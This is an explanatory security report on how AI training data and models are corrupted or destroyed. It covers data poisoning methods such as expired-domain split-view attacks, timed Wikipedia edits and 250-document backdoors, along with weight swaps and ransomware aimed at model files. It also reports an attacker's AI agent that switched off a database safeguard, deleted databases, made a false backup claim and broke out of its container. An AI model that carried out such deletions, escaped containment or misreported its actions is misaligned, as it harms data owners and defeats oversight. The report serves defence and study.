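# Data integrity and data availability threats to machine-learning systems, and why security guidance emphasises integrity

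## What do integrity and availability mean for machine-learning data and models?

Programmers write the training procedure for a machine-learning system, but the rules the finished model uses to read an X-ray or sort an email come from the examples it trained on. Securing the system therefore includes protecting those examples and the files that training produces. An attacker can corrupt them so that the system learns or does the wrong thing. An attacker can also destroy them, or lock their owner out, so that nobody can train, restore or run the system.

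Government guidance on AI data covers corruption much more than destruction. The main example is *AI Data Security* (2025), an information sheet that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and the cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers three areas of risk in depth: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, in which a deployed model's inputs gradually stop resembling its training data. Whether this emphasis is sensible depends partly on what "integrity" and "availability" cover, and officials do not all use the words in the same way.

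### Three properties and a hospital

Security specialists usually classify the harm an attacker can do by the property it affects: confidentiality, integrity or availability. The U.S. Code (2011) includes all three in its definition of information security. It defines confidentiality as keeping to the authorised limits on who may see information, integrity as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", and availability as "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information".

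A hospital might train a model on its own chest X-rays to flag collapsed lungs, so that a radiologist sees those patients first. A thief who copies the X-rays breaches confidentiality, but the model still works. Someone who relabels X-rays of collapsed lungs as healthy attacks integrity. A ransomware gang that encrypts the hospital's storage takes away availability.

### What there is to attack

The joint sheet follows six lifecycle stages, from "Plan & Design" to "Operate & Monitor", taken from the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body. A simpler sequence is enough for the hospital: collect, label, train, test, deploy, update. Each step produces something that is stored.

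The hospital begins by exporting X-rays from its imaging archive to use as training data. Provenance records should accompany them, showing where each image came from and how it was changed, such as by cropping it or removing the patient's name. If the hospital encrypts and signs its files, the keys are an asset too. If it loses a decryption key, nobody can read the X-rays, even though the files still exist.

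Radiologists then label each image. The label file can be smaller than a single X-ray, but it may well be the most expensive part of the project to replace, because specialists spent hundreds of hours judging the images.

Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, to reduce its errors on the labelled images. Long training runs also save checkpoints, states from which training can resume after a crash. Many organisations start from weights that another developer trained and adapt them to their own data. The hospital could probably download the original weights again, but not its own adapted version.

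The hospital holds back a set of labelled X-rays from training and uses them to test the model. An attacker who alters this test set can make a bad model look good. If the hospital loses the test set, it can no longer show that a retrained or restored model performs as well as the old one did.

Deploying the model puts a copy of its weights on a server that the reading room uses. Suppose the hospital also adds an assistant that drafts reports. Such an assistant often relies on a retrieval index, which is a searchable store of documents. Software picks relevant passages from the index and passes them to the model with the question. Anyone who can edit the index can change the assistant's answers without retraining the model.

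The cycle repeats as new X-rays arrive and radiologists correct the model's mistakes, and these corrections are used to train the next version. The NSA and its partners advise repeating verification whenever new data or user feedback enters the model. After a few years, the hospital holds several versions of its data and models.

AI assets are the stored items the system depends on: training data, labels, checkpoints, weights, retrieval indexes, test sets, provenance records and keys.

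### The definitions behind the 2025 sheet

The agencies took their wording for "data security" and "data integrity" from *The Intelligence Community Data Management Lexicon* (2022), a glossary from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). It defines data security as the ability to "protect data resources from unauthorized discovery, access ...". Under this definition, a wiped training set is a data security failure.

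Data integrity is the degree to which data "can be trusted due to its provenance, pedigree, lineage" and its conformity with business rules. Provenance covers the data's origin and custody, pedigree records quality checks and processing steps, and lineage is the path from the source to the present copy, including every alteration along the way. For data in motion, integrity is the degree to which the data has "verifiably not been changed unexpectedly by a person or NPE" (a non-person entity, such as a program).

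That second definition does not mention destruction. ODNI lists integrity and completeness as separate dimensions of data quality, and defines completeness as the degree to which all the required data is present. If half the hospital's X-rays vanish, the remaining half can still have perfect integrity in this sense. Availability has no entry of its own and appears only in the entry for "data protection", which covers the "privacy, safety, confidentiality, integrity, availability, and recovery of data". Data security, the term in the sheet's title, is one component of data protection, so recovery belongs to the broader term.

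Other official definitions draw the line between integrity and availability differently. The U.S. Code wording above treats destruction as a loss of integrity. So does the Code of Federal Regulations' *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2003), known as the HIPAA Security Rule, which U.S. hospitals must follow. Under the rule, information has integrity if nobody has altered or destroyed it without authority, and it is available if it is "accessible and useable upon demand by an authorized person". An X-ray deleted without authority therefore loses both integrity and availability.

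NIST's online glossary lists more than twenty definitions of *integrity* from different standards, and they disagree on whether destroying data violates its integrity. Several follow the statute and include destruction. The definition from NIST's main guide to managing cryptographic keys covers only unauthorised alteration. A third group refers to data modified or deleted "in an unauthorized and undetected manner", which seems to exclude a ransomware attack that the attacker reveals by demanding payment. Depending on the definition, wiping an archive may therefore count as an integrity failure, not count as one, or count only while it goes unnoticed.

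Whether a problem with patient records is labelled as one of integrity or availability makes little practical difference, because the HIPAA rule requires protection either way. Hospitals must keep "retrievable exact copies" of electronic health information and have a plan for restoring lost data. But this duty applies to patient information, and trained weights and checkpoints are not obviously that, so a hospital could plausibly comply while backing up its X-rays but not its model.

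Narrower definitions distinguish these cases. Data integrity means that data have a known origin and have not been changed without authority. Data availability means that data or a model still exist and that their owner can read them when needed. Under these definitions, the wiped archive is a failure of data availability, and the relabelled X-ray is a failure of data integrity.

### A working service with nothing behind it

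Availability has a second ambiguity, because the word can refer to stored data or to running services. A service is available when it answers its users in time. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) use this sense in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on hidden malicious behaviour in AI models. They take availability to mean that systems stay operational with minimal downtime, and their example of a threat is a denial-of-service attack on an AI data centre.

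In such an attack on the hospital, someone floods the server with requests, and the radiologists have to wait for their results. The service returns once the flood stops or an engineer blocks it. The X-rays, labels and weights are all still in place, so nothing needs to be restored.

A model can keep working after the data needed to retrain it is lost. If an intruder deletes a hospital's training archive, labels and checkpoints but misses the copy of the weights on the reading-room server, the model will still flag collapsed lungs promptly and correctly, and the month's uptime figures will be perfect. The hospital may discover the loss only when it buys a new type of scanner and has nothing to retrain the model on. A measure of service availability could not have revealed this loss, which is a reason for caution about any claim that AI developers already look after "availability" because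 outages cost them money.

Organisations usually express how much loss they can bear in two figures. The recovery point objective is how much recent work, measured in time, an organisation accepts losing. NIST's *RPO* entry defines it as "the point in time to which data must be recovered after an outage". The recovery time objective is the longest time the organisation accepts before an asset is usable again. Ohio State University's advice on disaster planning, citing NIST, expresses it as a limit on how long a system's components can remain in recovery. If the hospital saves its labels every night, it has in effect accepted losing up to a day of radiologists' work. It might tolerate a month without the training archive but only an hour without the weights on the reading-room server.

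### Why corrupted data can count as an availability attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy that NIST published to standardise the field's vocabulary, sorts attacks on machine-learning systems by the attacker's goal. In an availability breakdown, the attacker deliberately interferes with a system and keeps other people or programs from getting "timely and reliable access to its services". In an integrity violation, the attacker forces a system "to misperform against its intended objectives" and to produce predictions that suit the attacker.

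The first of these definitions, from the NIST taxonomy, is very close to the statute's, but it refers to timely and reliable access to *services* rather than *information*. For generative systems, which produce text or images, the equivalent phrase is access to "outputs or functionality".

The substitution moves a family of attacks from integrity to availability. Poisoning means inserting or altering training data, or altering a model's parameters, so that the resulting model misbehaves. Suppose someone slips so many mislabelled X-rays into the training set that the model does little better than guess on every patient. All the files still exist and the server answers in milliseconds, so in the narrower usage, data integrity has failed. Vassilev and colleagues instead classify the attack as "availability poisoning", because the damage to the model is so general that it can "effectively prevent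 its use". "Indiscriminate poisoning" is a clearer name, since the attack makes a model bad at everything and destroys no data.

The NIST classification is defensible. A radiologist with a worthless model is in much the same position as one with no model, so a taxonomy built around attackers' goals ought to group the two together. Because the taxonomy is organised by goal, one technique can also appear under two headings. NIST lists model poisoning (altering the model's parameters directly) under both availability and integrity for predictive systems such as the hospital's, and does the same with data poisoning for generative systems.

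Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy uses "availability" in a way that can mislead readers who associate the word with backups. For predictive systems, it lists three kinds of availability poisoning and the energy-latency attack, which increases the time and power a model needs to answer. For generative systems, it lists data poisoning and two forms of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the text a model receives. Neither list includes deleting the training set or encrypting the weights. The taxonomy is reasonably limited to attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, and leaves attacks on the underlying platforms to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies.

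It helps to describe separately what the attacker does to the data and what the user then experiences. For the hospital the combinations look like this:

| What the attacker does to the data | The user gets answers, but some are wrong | The user gets no usable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupts them | A few altered X-rays teach the model to miss collapsed lungs whenever a small mark appears in the image | Mass mislabelling makes the model worthless and the hospital switches it off |
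| Destroys or locks them | Deleting all X-rays from portable machines before retraining leaves the model poor at reading such images | Ransomware encrypts the weights and every copy of them, and the model cannot load |

The portable machines are the least familiar case. Hospitals use them for patients too ill to leave their beds, so the retrained model would fail on some of the people who need it most. If the attacker intended this, it fits NIST's definition of an integrity violation, even though every X-ray left in the archive is genuine and unaltered. An intact backup of the archive would fix the problem. By contrast, NIST classifies the mass mislabelling under availability, but a backup made after the attack would restore the wrong labels.

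## How do attackers corrupt training data and models?

During training, each adjustment to the weights moves the model's output for an X-ray slightly closer to that X-ray's label. The training program doesn't check whether the label is true, so if the file lists a collapsed lung as healthy, the model becomes slightly more likely to output "healthy" for every similar image.

A few accidental errors do little harm, because thousands of correct labels push the weights the other way. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, point out that large models tolerate a good deal of random error, but a tiny amount of deliberately chosen data can teach them a specific mistake. The effect of bad examples largely depends on whether the clean data contradict them. Suppose an attacker adds a small mark to fifty X-rays of collapsed lungs and labels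 them all healthy. No other X-ray in the archive carries the mark, so nothing contradicts the false labels. The model can learn that the mark means "healthy" and still read unmarked X-rays as well as before.

### Types of attack and the access they need

The marked X-rays would plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the attacker's trigger (here, the mark) is in the input. In targeted poisoning, the attacker picks an input or topic in advance, such as a particular photograph, and adds training examples that make the model wrong about it without a trigger. In both cases, the model behaves normally on everything else.

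Indiscriminate poisoning lowers a model's overall performance. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on models that handle several kinds of input, distinguishes label flipping, which has this effect, from backdoors, which leave accuracy on clean inputs intact. An attacker can also alter the stored weights without changing the data.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Access the attacker needs |
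|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | Some examples related to a chosen input | A way to place content where the developer collects data, or write access to the dataset |
| Backdoor | Some examples that pair a trigger with a chosen behaviour | The same, plus a trigger that will turn up in the model's input later |
| Indiscriminate poisoning | A much larger share of the examples | The same routes as for targeted poisoning, on a far greater scale |
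| Weight tampering | The stored model itself | Write access to the developer's storage, or control of a model file that others download |

Outsiders can reach some training data much more easily than the rest. Developers usually train a language model first on an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web (pretraining), and then on smaller, selected datasets that teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests (post-training). Banerjee and Aarne note that an outsider can poison pretraining data without breaking into anything, but cannot control whether the poison survives filtering. Most post-training data are private, so poisoning them usually takes an insider, who can also study the filters and write examples that pass. User feedback is an exception. If a developer trains on thumbs-up ratings, a group of users could reward bad answers until the model gives more of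 them.

An attacker can corrupt a retrieval index without any retraining, and may need only a few malicious documents to do so. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats to generative AI, cites an experiment in which attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents per targeted question.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

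For years, research on poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could already change the training set. Carlini and colleagues found two ways an outsider could alter datasets that people were using.

One way to corrupt training data is to buy expired domain names that an image dataset links to. The publisher of LAION-400M, for example, supplies a list of about 400 million web addresses and captions instead of the images themselves. Anyone who wants the dataset downloads the images from those addresses, perhaps years after the list came out. By then some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys one controls which images later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the people who compiled the list and the people who use it see different content.

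"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that an attacker could gain control of at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset it studied by buying lapsed domains for less than $60 a year. For $1,000, the paper's table gives minimum shares from 0.01% to 0.61%, depending on the dataset, although its text puts the range at 0.02% to 0.79%. Older datasets were generally more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed. But COYO-700M, a collection of 747 million images, was vulnerable on the day of its release because its makers had taken nearly a year to gather it. An attacker with $1,000 could have bought control of 0.1% of its images that day.

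Carlini and colleagues tested whether poisoning such small shares of a dataset could affect a model. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images, all from domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. That is 0.00025% of the dataset, whereas 0.01% would be about 40,000 images. They then trained a model on this copy to match images with text. The poison made the model misclassify the targeted image in 60% of cases. Attempts to make a safety filter flag a harmless image as obscene succeeded more than 90% of the time.

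The estimates use July 2023 prices and cover only domain registration. They assume that an attacker can change an image but not its caption, and can reach only people who download the dataset after the domains change hands. People do still download the datasets, though. Carlini and colleagues bought some of the domains, logged the requests, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. The estimates also assume that downloaders do not check whether an image has changed. Six of the datasets have since adopted hashes (digital fingerprints of the original files), so a downloader who uses them would discard a substituted image.

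Julian Togelius, an AI researcher at New York University, doubted in Fast Company Middle East that the attack has many practical uses, because finding the right addresses, buying the domains and preparing the material would probably take more effort than the result is worth. The $60 figure excludes that labour. But his objection is about motive, and it applies less to an attacker who has a specific target and is paid to do the work.

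The other route uses Wikipedia, a common source of training text. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. If a bad edit is live when the snapshot program copies the page, it stays in that snapshot even after editors remove it from the site. The program copied English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. Each run took nearly a day and covered the articles in a predictable order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes. Since about 32% of reversions took more than an hour, a well-timed edit would often survive long enough to be copied.

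Combining the two, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. For ethical reasons, they worked from records of past edits instead of making their own. They did not account for limits on how fast one person can edit or for bans on abusive accounts, and they concede that an attacker would be unlikely to reach 6.5% in practice. However, they also assumed only one attempt per article, which lowers the estimate. The same method gave estimates from 0.95% to 25.3% for Wikipedias in other languages, with a median of 8.2%.

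### Backdoors from 250 documents

Earlier experiments on language models measured poisoned data as a percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. This made large models look safer, since 0.1% of a larger corpus is more text for an attacker to supply. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage or the number of poisoned documents.

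Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions, and repeated every combination three times. They chose a simple backdoor, in which the model should produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a working backdoor.

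The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the increase exceeded 200. The 13-billion-parameter models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest ones, but this had almost no effect on the result.

The poisoned documents made up a small share of the training data. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard rule for using computing power efficiently.

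| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

If the attacker needed to supply 0.1% of the largest corpus, that would take 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the same length. Writing and placing 250 is much less work, and a bigger corpus gives the attacker more places to put them.

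Researchers have not settled why more clean text fails to dilute the poison. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the poison's smaller share of the training data, and that a model may need a certain number of separate weight adjustments on poisoned text. The marked X-rays suggest that dilution also fails partly because clean text that never contains the trigger does not contradict the poison.

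The same pattern held for other behaviours. In one experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, researchers poisoned the fine-tuning of an existing 8-billion-parameter model so that it would comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

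The figure of 250 documents may not hold for other attacks. Producing gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to plant, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training. They also placed the documents in the corpus themselves, bypassing any filter that might have removed them.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) attempted a harder attack, a backdoor that would make an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer) run an attacker's command. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then turned them into agents with clean post-training. In five runs with 250 poisoned documents, covering all three sizes, the success rate was zero. They measured success after post-training, and an untuned model rarely shows this behaviour anyway, so it is unclear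 whether the backdoor never formed or formed and then disappeared.

Larger doses of poison did work. When poison made up 0.1% of the corpus, the largest finished agent, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts with the more effective of two kinds of trigger. The rate was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. With the other kind of trigger, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%.

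The number of documents did not reliably predict success either. With the weaker trigger, 50,000 documents gave success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in the small, middle and large models. These were single runs, and results varied a lot between repeats elsewhere in the study, so the figures don't establish a trend. Still, they make it doubtful that any one count applies to every behaviour. Neither team trained a model with more than 13 billion parameters, which is far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

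### Getting poison past the filters

Before training, developers discard much of the data they collect from the web. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment left on someone else's web page would survive this filtering. To simulate such comments, they replaced existing ones in their own copies of real pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

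Graf and colleagues found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. Of the planted comments, 71.9% survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those then survived the filters for spam-like text, language and quality. Multiplying the three figures gives a success rate of about 0.13%. At that rate, getting 250 poisoned pages into the training data would take about 190,000 attempts, and Graf and colleagues put the range at 100,000 to 1 million. They consider this feasible with automated posting. Since they posted nothing on live sites, their estimate leaves out moderators and spam blockers, which would presumably raise the number of attempts needed.

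This estimate is also hard to combine with the 250-document result because the texts differ in length. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, whereas the documents that Souly and colleagues planted averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments would contain only a few per cent as much poison. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, rewriting removed gibberish-type poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims.

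False claims may therefore be the more realistic threat from comment sections. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and the models' output then favoured the same company. In their tests, larger models kept less of this bias after instruction training, the opposite of the trend that Hu and colleagues report for their backdoor.

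Graf and colleagues report that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training corpus. Even if an attacker poisoned the full 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles, they would make up only about 0.004% of the corpus. But English Wikipedia has millions of articles, so 6.5% of them is still hundreds of thousands of documents.

### Making a model worse at everything

Indiscriminate poisoning is a much less efficient attack, because the clean data contradict it. If someone flips the hospital's labels at random, the true label for any type of X-ray remains the more common one until half the labels are wrong, so with enough data a model can still learn the right answer. An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can do more damage with fewer flips, but the correct examples still counteract the attack.

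For language models, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how overall quality falls as the poisoned share rises. They start with a simple theory. If a share ε of the data is poisoned, training minimises

(1 − ε) × clean loss + ε × poison loss,

where "loss" is the model's average error. Without poison, training would settle at the bottom of a valley in the clean loss. A small amount of poison moves the weights away from the bottom by a distance proportional to ε. Near the bottom of a smooth valley, the height rises with the square of the distance, so the damage is proportional to ε². Cutting the poison to a tenth cuts the damage to a hundredth, which is why small doses achieve so little.

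Real models do not follow this rule exactly. Halder and colleagues compared language models trained on partly corrupted text with models trained on clean text. The damage scaled as a power of ε, but the exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with the model's size and the length of training. They show that the exponent can fall below two when rare examples carry much of the useful information, in which case small amounts of corruption would do more damage than the simple theory predicts.

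The damage grows gradually, so there is no natural threshold at which it becomes serious. Halder and colleagues poisoned larger shares of the data than backdoor studies do because they wanted to measure overall decline. Poisoning 1% of the training data for the 13-billion-parameter models above, for example, would require 2.6 billion tokens, or about 1.5 million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. That is roughly 6,000 times what the gibberish backdoor needed.

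An attack of that size is hard to hide. There is enough poisoned material to turn up in samples of the data, and the damage appears in the performance figures that developers already check. Banerjee and Aarne, who call the deliberate degrading of a model "sabotage", consider it relatively easy to detect with ordinary performance tests. Mild sabotage could still be mistaken for a disappointing training run, but the attacker would gain only a slightly worse model. A backdoor does not lower general performance in this way. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

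### Changing the weights directly

An attacker with write access to a developer's stored models can corrupt them directly, without poisoning any data. Crude changes are easy to spot, according to Banerjee and Aarne. Setting many weights to zero leaves visible zeros in the file, and adding random noise suddenly raises the model's error, which developers usually record at every checkpoint.

A greater concern is that an attacker will train a compromised version of the model elsewhere and replace the genuine file with it. A well-made substitute can perform just as well in tests, so the developer has to verify the file itself, for instance by comparing it with a fingerprint recorded earlier. The attacker needs access to the storage and either a copy of the model or the means to train a similar one. That is much more than an attacker needs to edit a web page, although an insider may already have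 most of it.

The swap can also happen before the developer receives the model. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* lists compromised model files passed to downstream users among the main attacks on models. If the hospital started with compromised weights, it could check all its own X-rays and labels and still deploy a model with a backdoor.

### Poisoning outside the laboratory

Confirmed cases are scarce. In *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, a talk on the same work, Carlini (2023) remarked that there were "almost no 'real' attacks", despite about 6,000 papers on attacks against machine learning. He and his colleagues had looked for signs that anyone was already using expired domains in this way, by searching two datasets for domains that had both changed hands and begun to serve different images. They found a single match in one dataset, a domain speculator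 who returned an advertisement for every request, and none in the other, LAION-400M.

That search covered one technique and ended in 2022. Millions of domains in LAION-400M had at least one altered image, apparently mostly for innocent reasons, and the team inspected only a few thousand of them by hand. Attackers already buy expired domains for other purposes, such as spreading malware, so the skills are common. Victims of a successful backdoor would also have little reason to report anything. The lack of known cases is some, but not very strong, evidence that such attacks are rare.

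The best-known claim of a real attack concerns R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. Banerjee and Aarne write as fact that a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" planted malicious text in public code repositories, that DeepSeek trained R1 on it, and that users could then get around the model's safety rules. Their only source is a post that Pliny co-wrote.

The story is plausible, since outsiders can publish code and developers train on it. But people regularly bypass models' safety rules without poisoning anything, so a successful bypass does not show that poisoning caused it. Better evidence would be proof that the text was in R1's training data and that a comparison model trained without it resisted the same prompts. DeepSeek published R1's weights but not its training data, so outsiders cannot check either.

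## How are AI data and models destroyed or withheld?

Destroying a model, unlike poisoning one, takes no understanding of how it learns. If a hospital trains a model on X-rays, the images, labels and model weights are ordinary files, so anyone who can delete or encrypt other files on the same storage can usually do the same to these.

NIST's taxonomy leaves such attacks to conventional catalogues of hacking techniques. One of these is MITRE ATT&CK, maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. Its entry for ransomware, *Data Encrypted for Impact* (2019), classes the technique as an attack on availability. One of its examples is a version of the Akira ransomware that by default targets the folder where VMware servers keep virtual machines, which are whole simulated computers stored as files. If one of those machines held the hospital's model, the attacker would encrypt it without knowing it was there.

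A loss of data or a model is permanent only if no readable copy survives beyond the reach of the attacker or accident. The conditions for permanent loss depend on how the loss happens.

| Route | AI assets most exposed | When the loss is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion with stolen or insider credentials | Everything the account can change, sometimes including the backups | The account could delete every copy |
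| Encryption for ransom | Weights, checkpoints, training data and retrieval indexes on shared or cloud storage | The owner has no clean copy and never gets a working key |
| Loss of a key | Whatever the owner encrypted with it | Nobody has another copy of the key or an unencrypted copy of the data |
| Withdrawal by a host | Public datasets, base models, and models that run only on a provider's servers | Nobody who kept a copy will share it |
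| Deletion by an AI agent | Everything the agent has permission to change | The agent could delete every copy |
| Physical loss of a data centre | Everything in the building | No copy exists at another site |

### Deletion by intruders and insiders

An intruder with an administrator's password can delete files with the same commands the administrator uses. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes such an attack on a live database server, in which the attacker left most of the work to an AI agent. JADEPUFFER is Sysdig's name for the attacker. Clark directs threat research at Sysdig, a cloud security software company.

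The agent got in through a different server running Langflow, an open-source tool for building applications around language models. A known flaw let anyone on the internet run code on that server without logging in. From there, the agent connected to the database server with administrator credentials. Sysdig did not see where these came from, but in ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*, Clark says that a person had found the initial credentials, chosen the victim and set up the infrastructure.

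The agent encrypted some of the data and then deleted whole databases. When one deletion failed because other records depended on the data, it turned off the check that had blocked it and tried again. According to a comment in its code, the data were "already backed up" to another server, but Clark found no evidence of this. If the claim was false, the attacker had no copy of the data to sell back.

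The harm was deliberate, but Clark does not report that the victim lost any AI assets, so for AI the case is only an analogy. Before the agent reached the databases, it opened a file store with the software's default password and listed the contents, which included application data, backups and machine-learning files. It was looking for more credentials, and Clark does not say that it damaged anything there. The same password might have been enough for an attacker to destroy a model along with its backup.

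An insider may already have the access needed for an attack. TechNode (2024) reported in November that a Beijing court would hear a lawsuit by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, against a former doctoral intern surnamed Tian. ByteDance alleges that Tian tampered with the code of a model-training project in June and July 2024 out of dissatisfaction with how the company allocated resources. ByteDance dismissed Tian that August and is seeking 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages and a public apology.

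These are one side's allegations, reported before any ruling. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) traces the claim of deliberate sabotage to an internal ByteDance memo cited by another outlet, Legal Weekly. Tian did not immediately respond to messages. The size of the loss is also unclear. ByteDance says the tampering affected a research project in one team but no official projects, and according to Firstpost it called rumours of losses involving thousands of GPUs (the processors used for training) or millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated".

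None of these outlets reports that Tian deleted stored weights or data. The alleged target was work in progress, which does not fit neatly into either category of attack. If a hospital employee secretly made every training run crash, the X-rays, labels and old weights would survive, but there would be no new model. The hospital could repeat the runs once it found the cause, but it would have lost weeks of time and the computing time already used.

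### Encryption for ransom

A ransomware attacker encrypts the victim's files and offers to sell the key. This usually involves running a malicious program on the victim's computers, but a campaign that became public in January 2025 did not use one.

The victims were customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out storage in containers called buckets. AWS lets customers send an encryption key with a file. It encrypts the file with the key and then discards the key, so that only the customer can read the file. Halcyon's *Abusing AWS Native Services* (2025) explains how an attacker used this feature against customers. Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection, calls the attacker Codefinger.

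Codefinger first obtained customers' access credentials, some of which their owners had accidentally made public. It then used the feature to encrypt the stored files with its own key. AWS logged only a fingerprint of that key, which is not enough to reconstruct it. Codefinger also set the files to be deleted within seven days and left a ransom note in each folder, warning that negotiations would end if the victim changed the account's permissions.

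Halcyon identified two victims. AWS's *Preventing unintended encryption of Amazon S3 objects* does not give a number of victims, but confirms that AWS staff saw a rise in this activity and that the attackers used valid credentials rather than a flaw in the service. AWS says its automatic defences stopped "a high percentage of attempts", but admits that it cannot reliably tell malicious requests from legitimate ones, since both come with the right credentials.

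According to Halcyon, there was no known way to recover the data without paying. That is true of the encrypted copy, but the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Amazon Web Services S3 Buckets* (2025) notes that a victim could restore the files if versioning was on, a setting that keeps the earlier version whenever someone overwrites a file. Victims without an earlier copy could lose their data permanently.

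AWS has since made the technique harder to use. In April 2026 it began disabling encryption with customer-supplied keys by default for new buckets, according to its announcement *Amazon S3 starts rolling out new security best practice* (2026). It is doing the same for existing buckets in accounts that hold no files encrypted this way. It leaves existing buckets unchanged in accounts that do hold such files, so those customers still have to protect themselves.

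Codefinger clearly meant harm, but neither Halcyon nor AWS mentions AI assets among the encrypted files. The method works on any file, though, and training data and checkpoints are commonly kept in cloud buckets. If the hospital kept its X-rays, labels and saved models in one bucket, an attacker could lock all three with a single stolen credential that had permission to read and write there.

### Ransomware that looks for models

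A few days after the database attack, JADEPUFFER returned to the same Langflow server with a new program, ENCFORGE. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, describes ENCFORGE as ransomware "built specifically for AI and machine learning (ML) infrastructure".

The main evidence is the list of about 180 file types that ENCFORGE encrypts. Clark names 22 that belong to machine learning or data analysis. They cover the common formats for weights and checkpoints, a format for the searchable indexes that retrieval systems use, and several formats for training data. Some of these are also common outside AI. Companies keep business records in Parquet files, and scientists store measurements in HDF5. But safetensors and GGUF files hold model weights and little else, so whoever wrote the list must have had AI models in mind.

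The program's help text supports the same conclusion. It explains how to add file types to the list, and its examples are an old format for model weights and a format for small add-ons that adapt a model to a particular task. A hospital's adapted model might consist of a public base model and one of these add-ons, and the hospital could not download the add-on again.

ENCFORGE encrypts files with a key specific to that run, then encrypts this key with a public key built into the program. Only the attacker's matching private key can decrypt it. The program encrypts only parts of each file, a common way for ransomware to save time. This shortcut presumably matters more for AI than for office documents, because a file of model weights can be many gigabytes long and is useless if large parts of it are unreadable.

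The version of ENCFORGE Clark examined ran on Linux but also contained code to delete the snapshots that Windows keeps for recovering files. It could not send data anywhere. Many ransomware groups steal a copy of the data before encrypting it so they can threaten to publish it if the victim refuses to pay. ENCFORGE's operator could not do this with the program alone, and Clark saw no sign of theft by other means during the session. A victim with a good backup would therefore have had little reason to pay.

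The agent was working inside a container, an isolated environment meant to keep an application away from the rest of the machine, and its first attempt to download the ENCFORGE program failed. It then wrote and corrected a series of scripts, and in less than five and a half minutes it had a way out of the container.

Model weights are files, so a copy of them can restore a wiped model. Clark's claim that encrypted AI models, unlike the usual targets of ransomware, "cannot be restored after they are wiped" is therefore wrong as a general statement. Clark himself discusses restoring models from backups and advises companies to keep offline or immutable (unalterable) snapshots. It would be more defensible to claim that companies often fail to back up their models, but he gives no figures for how many fail to do so.

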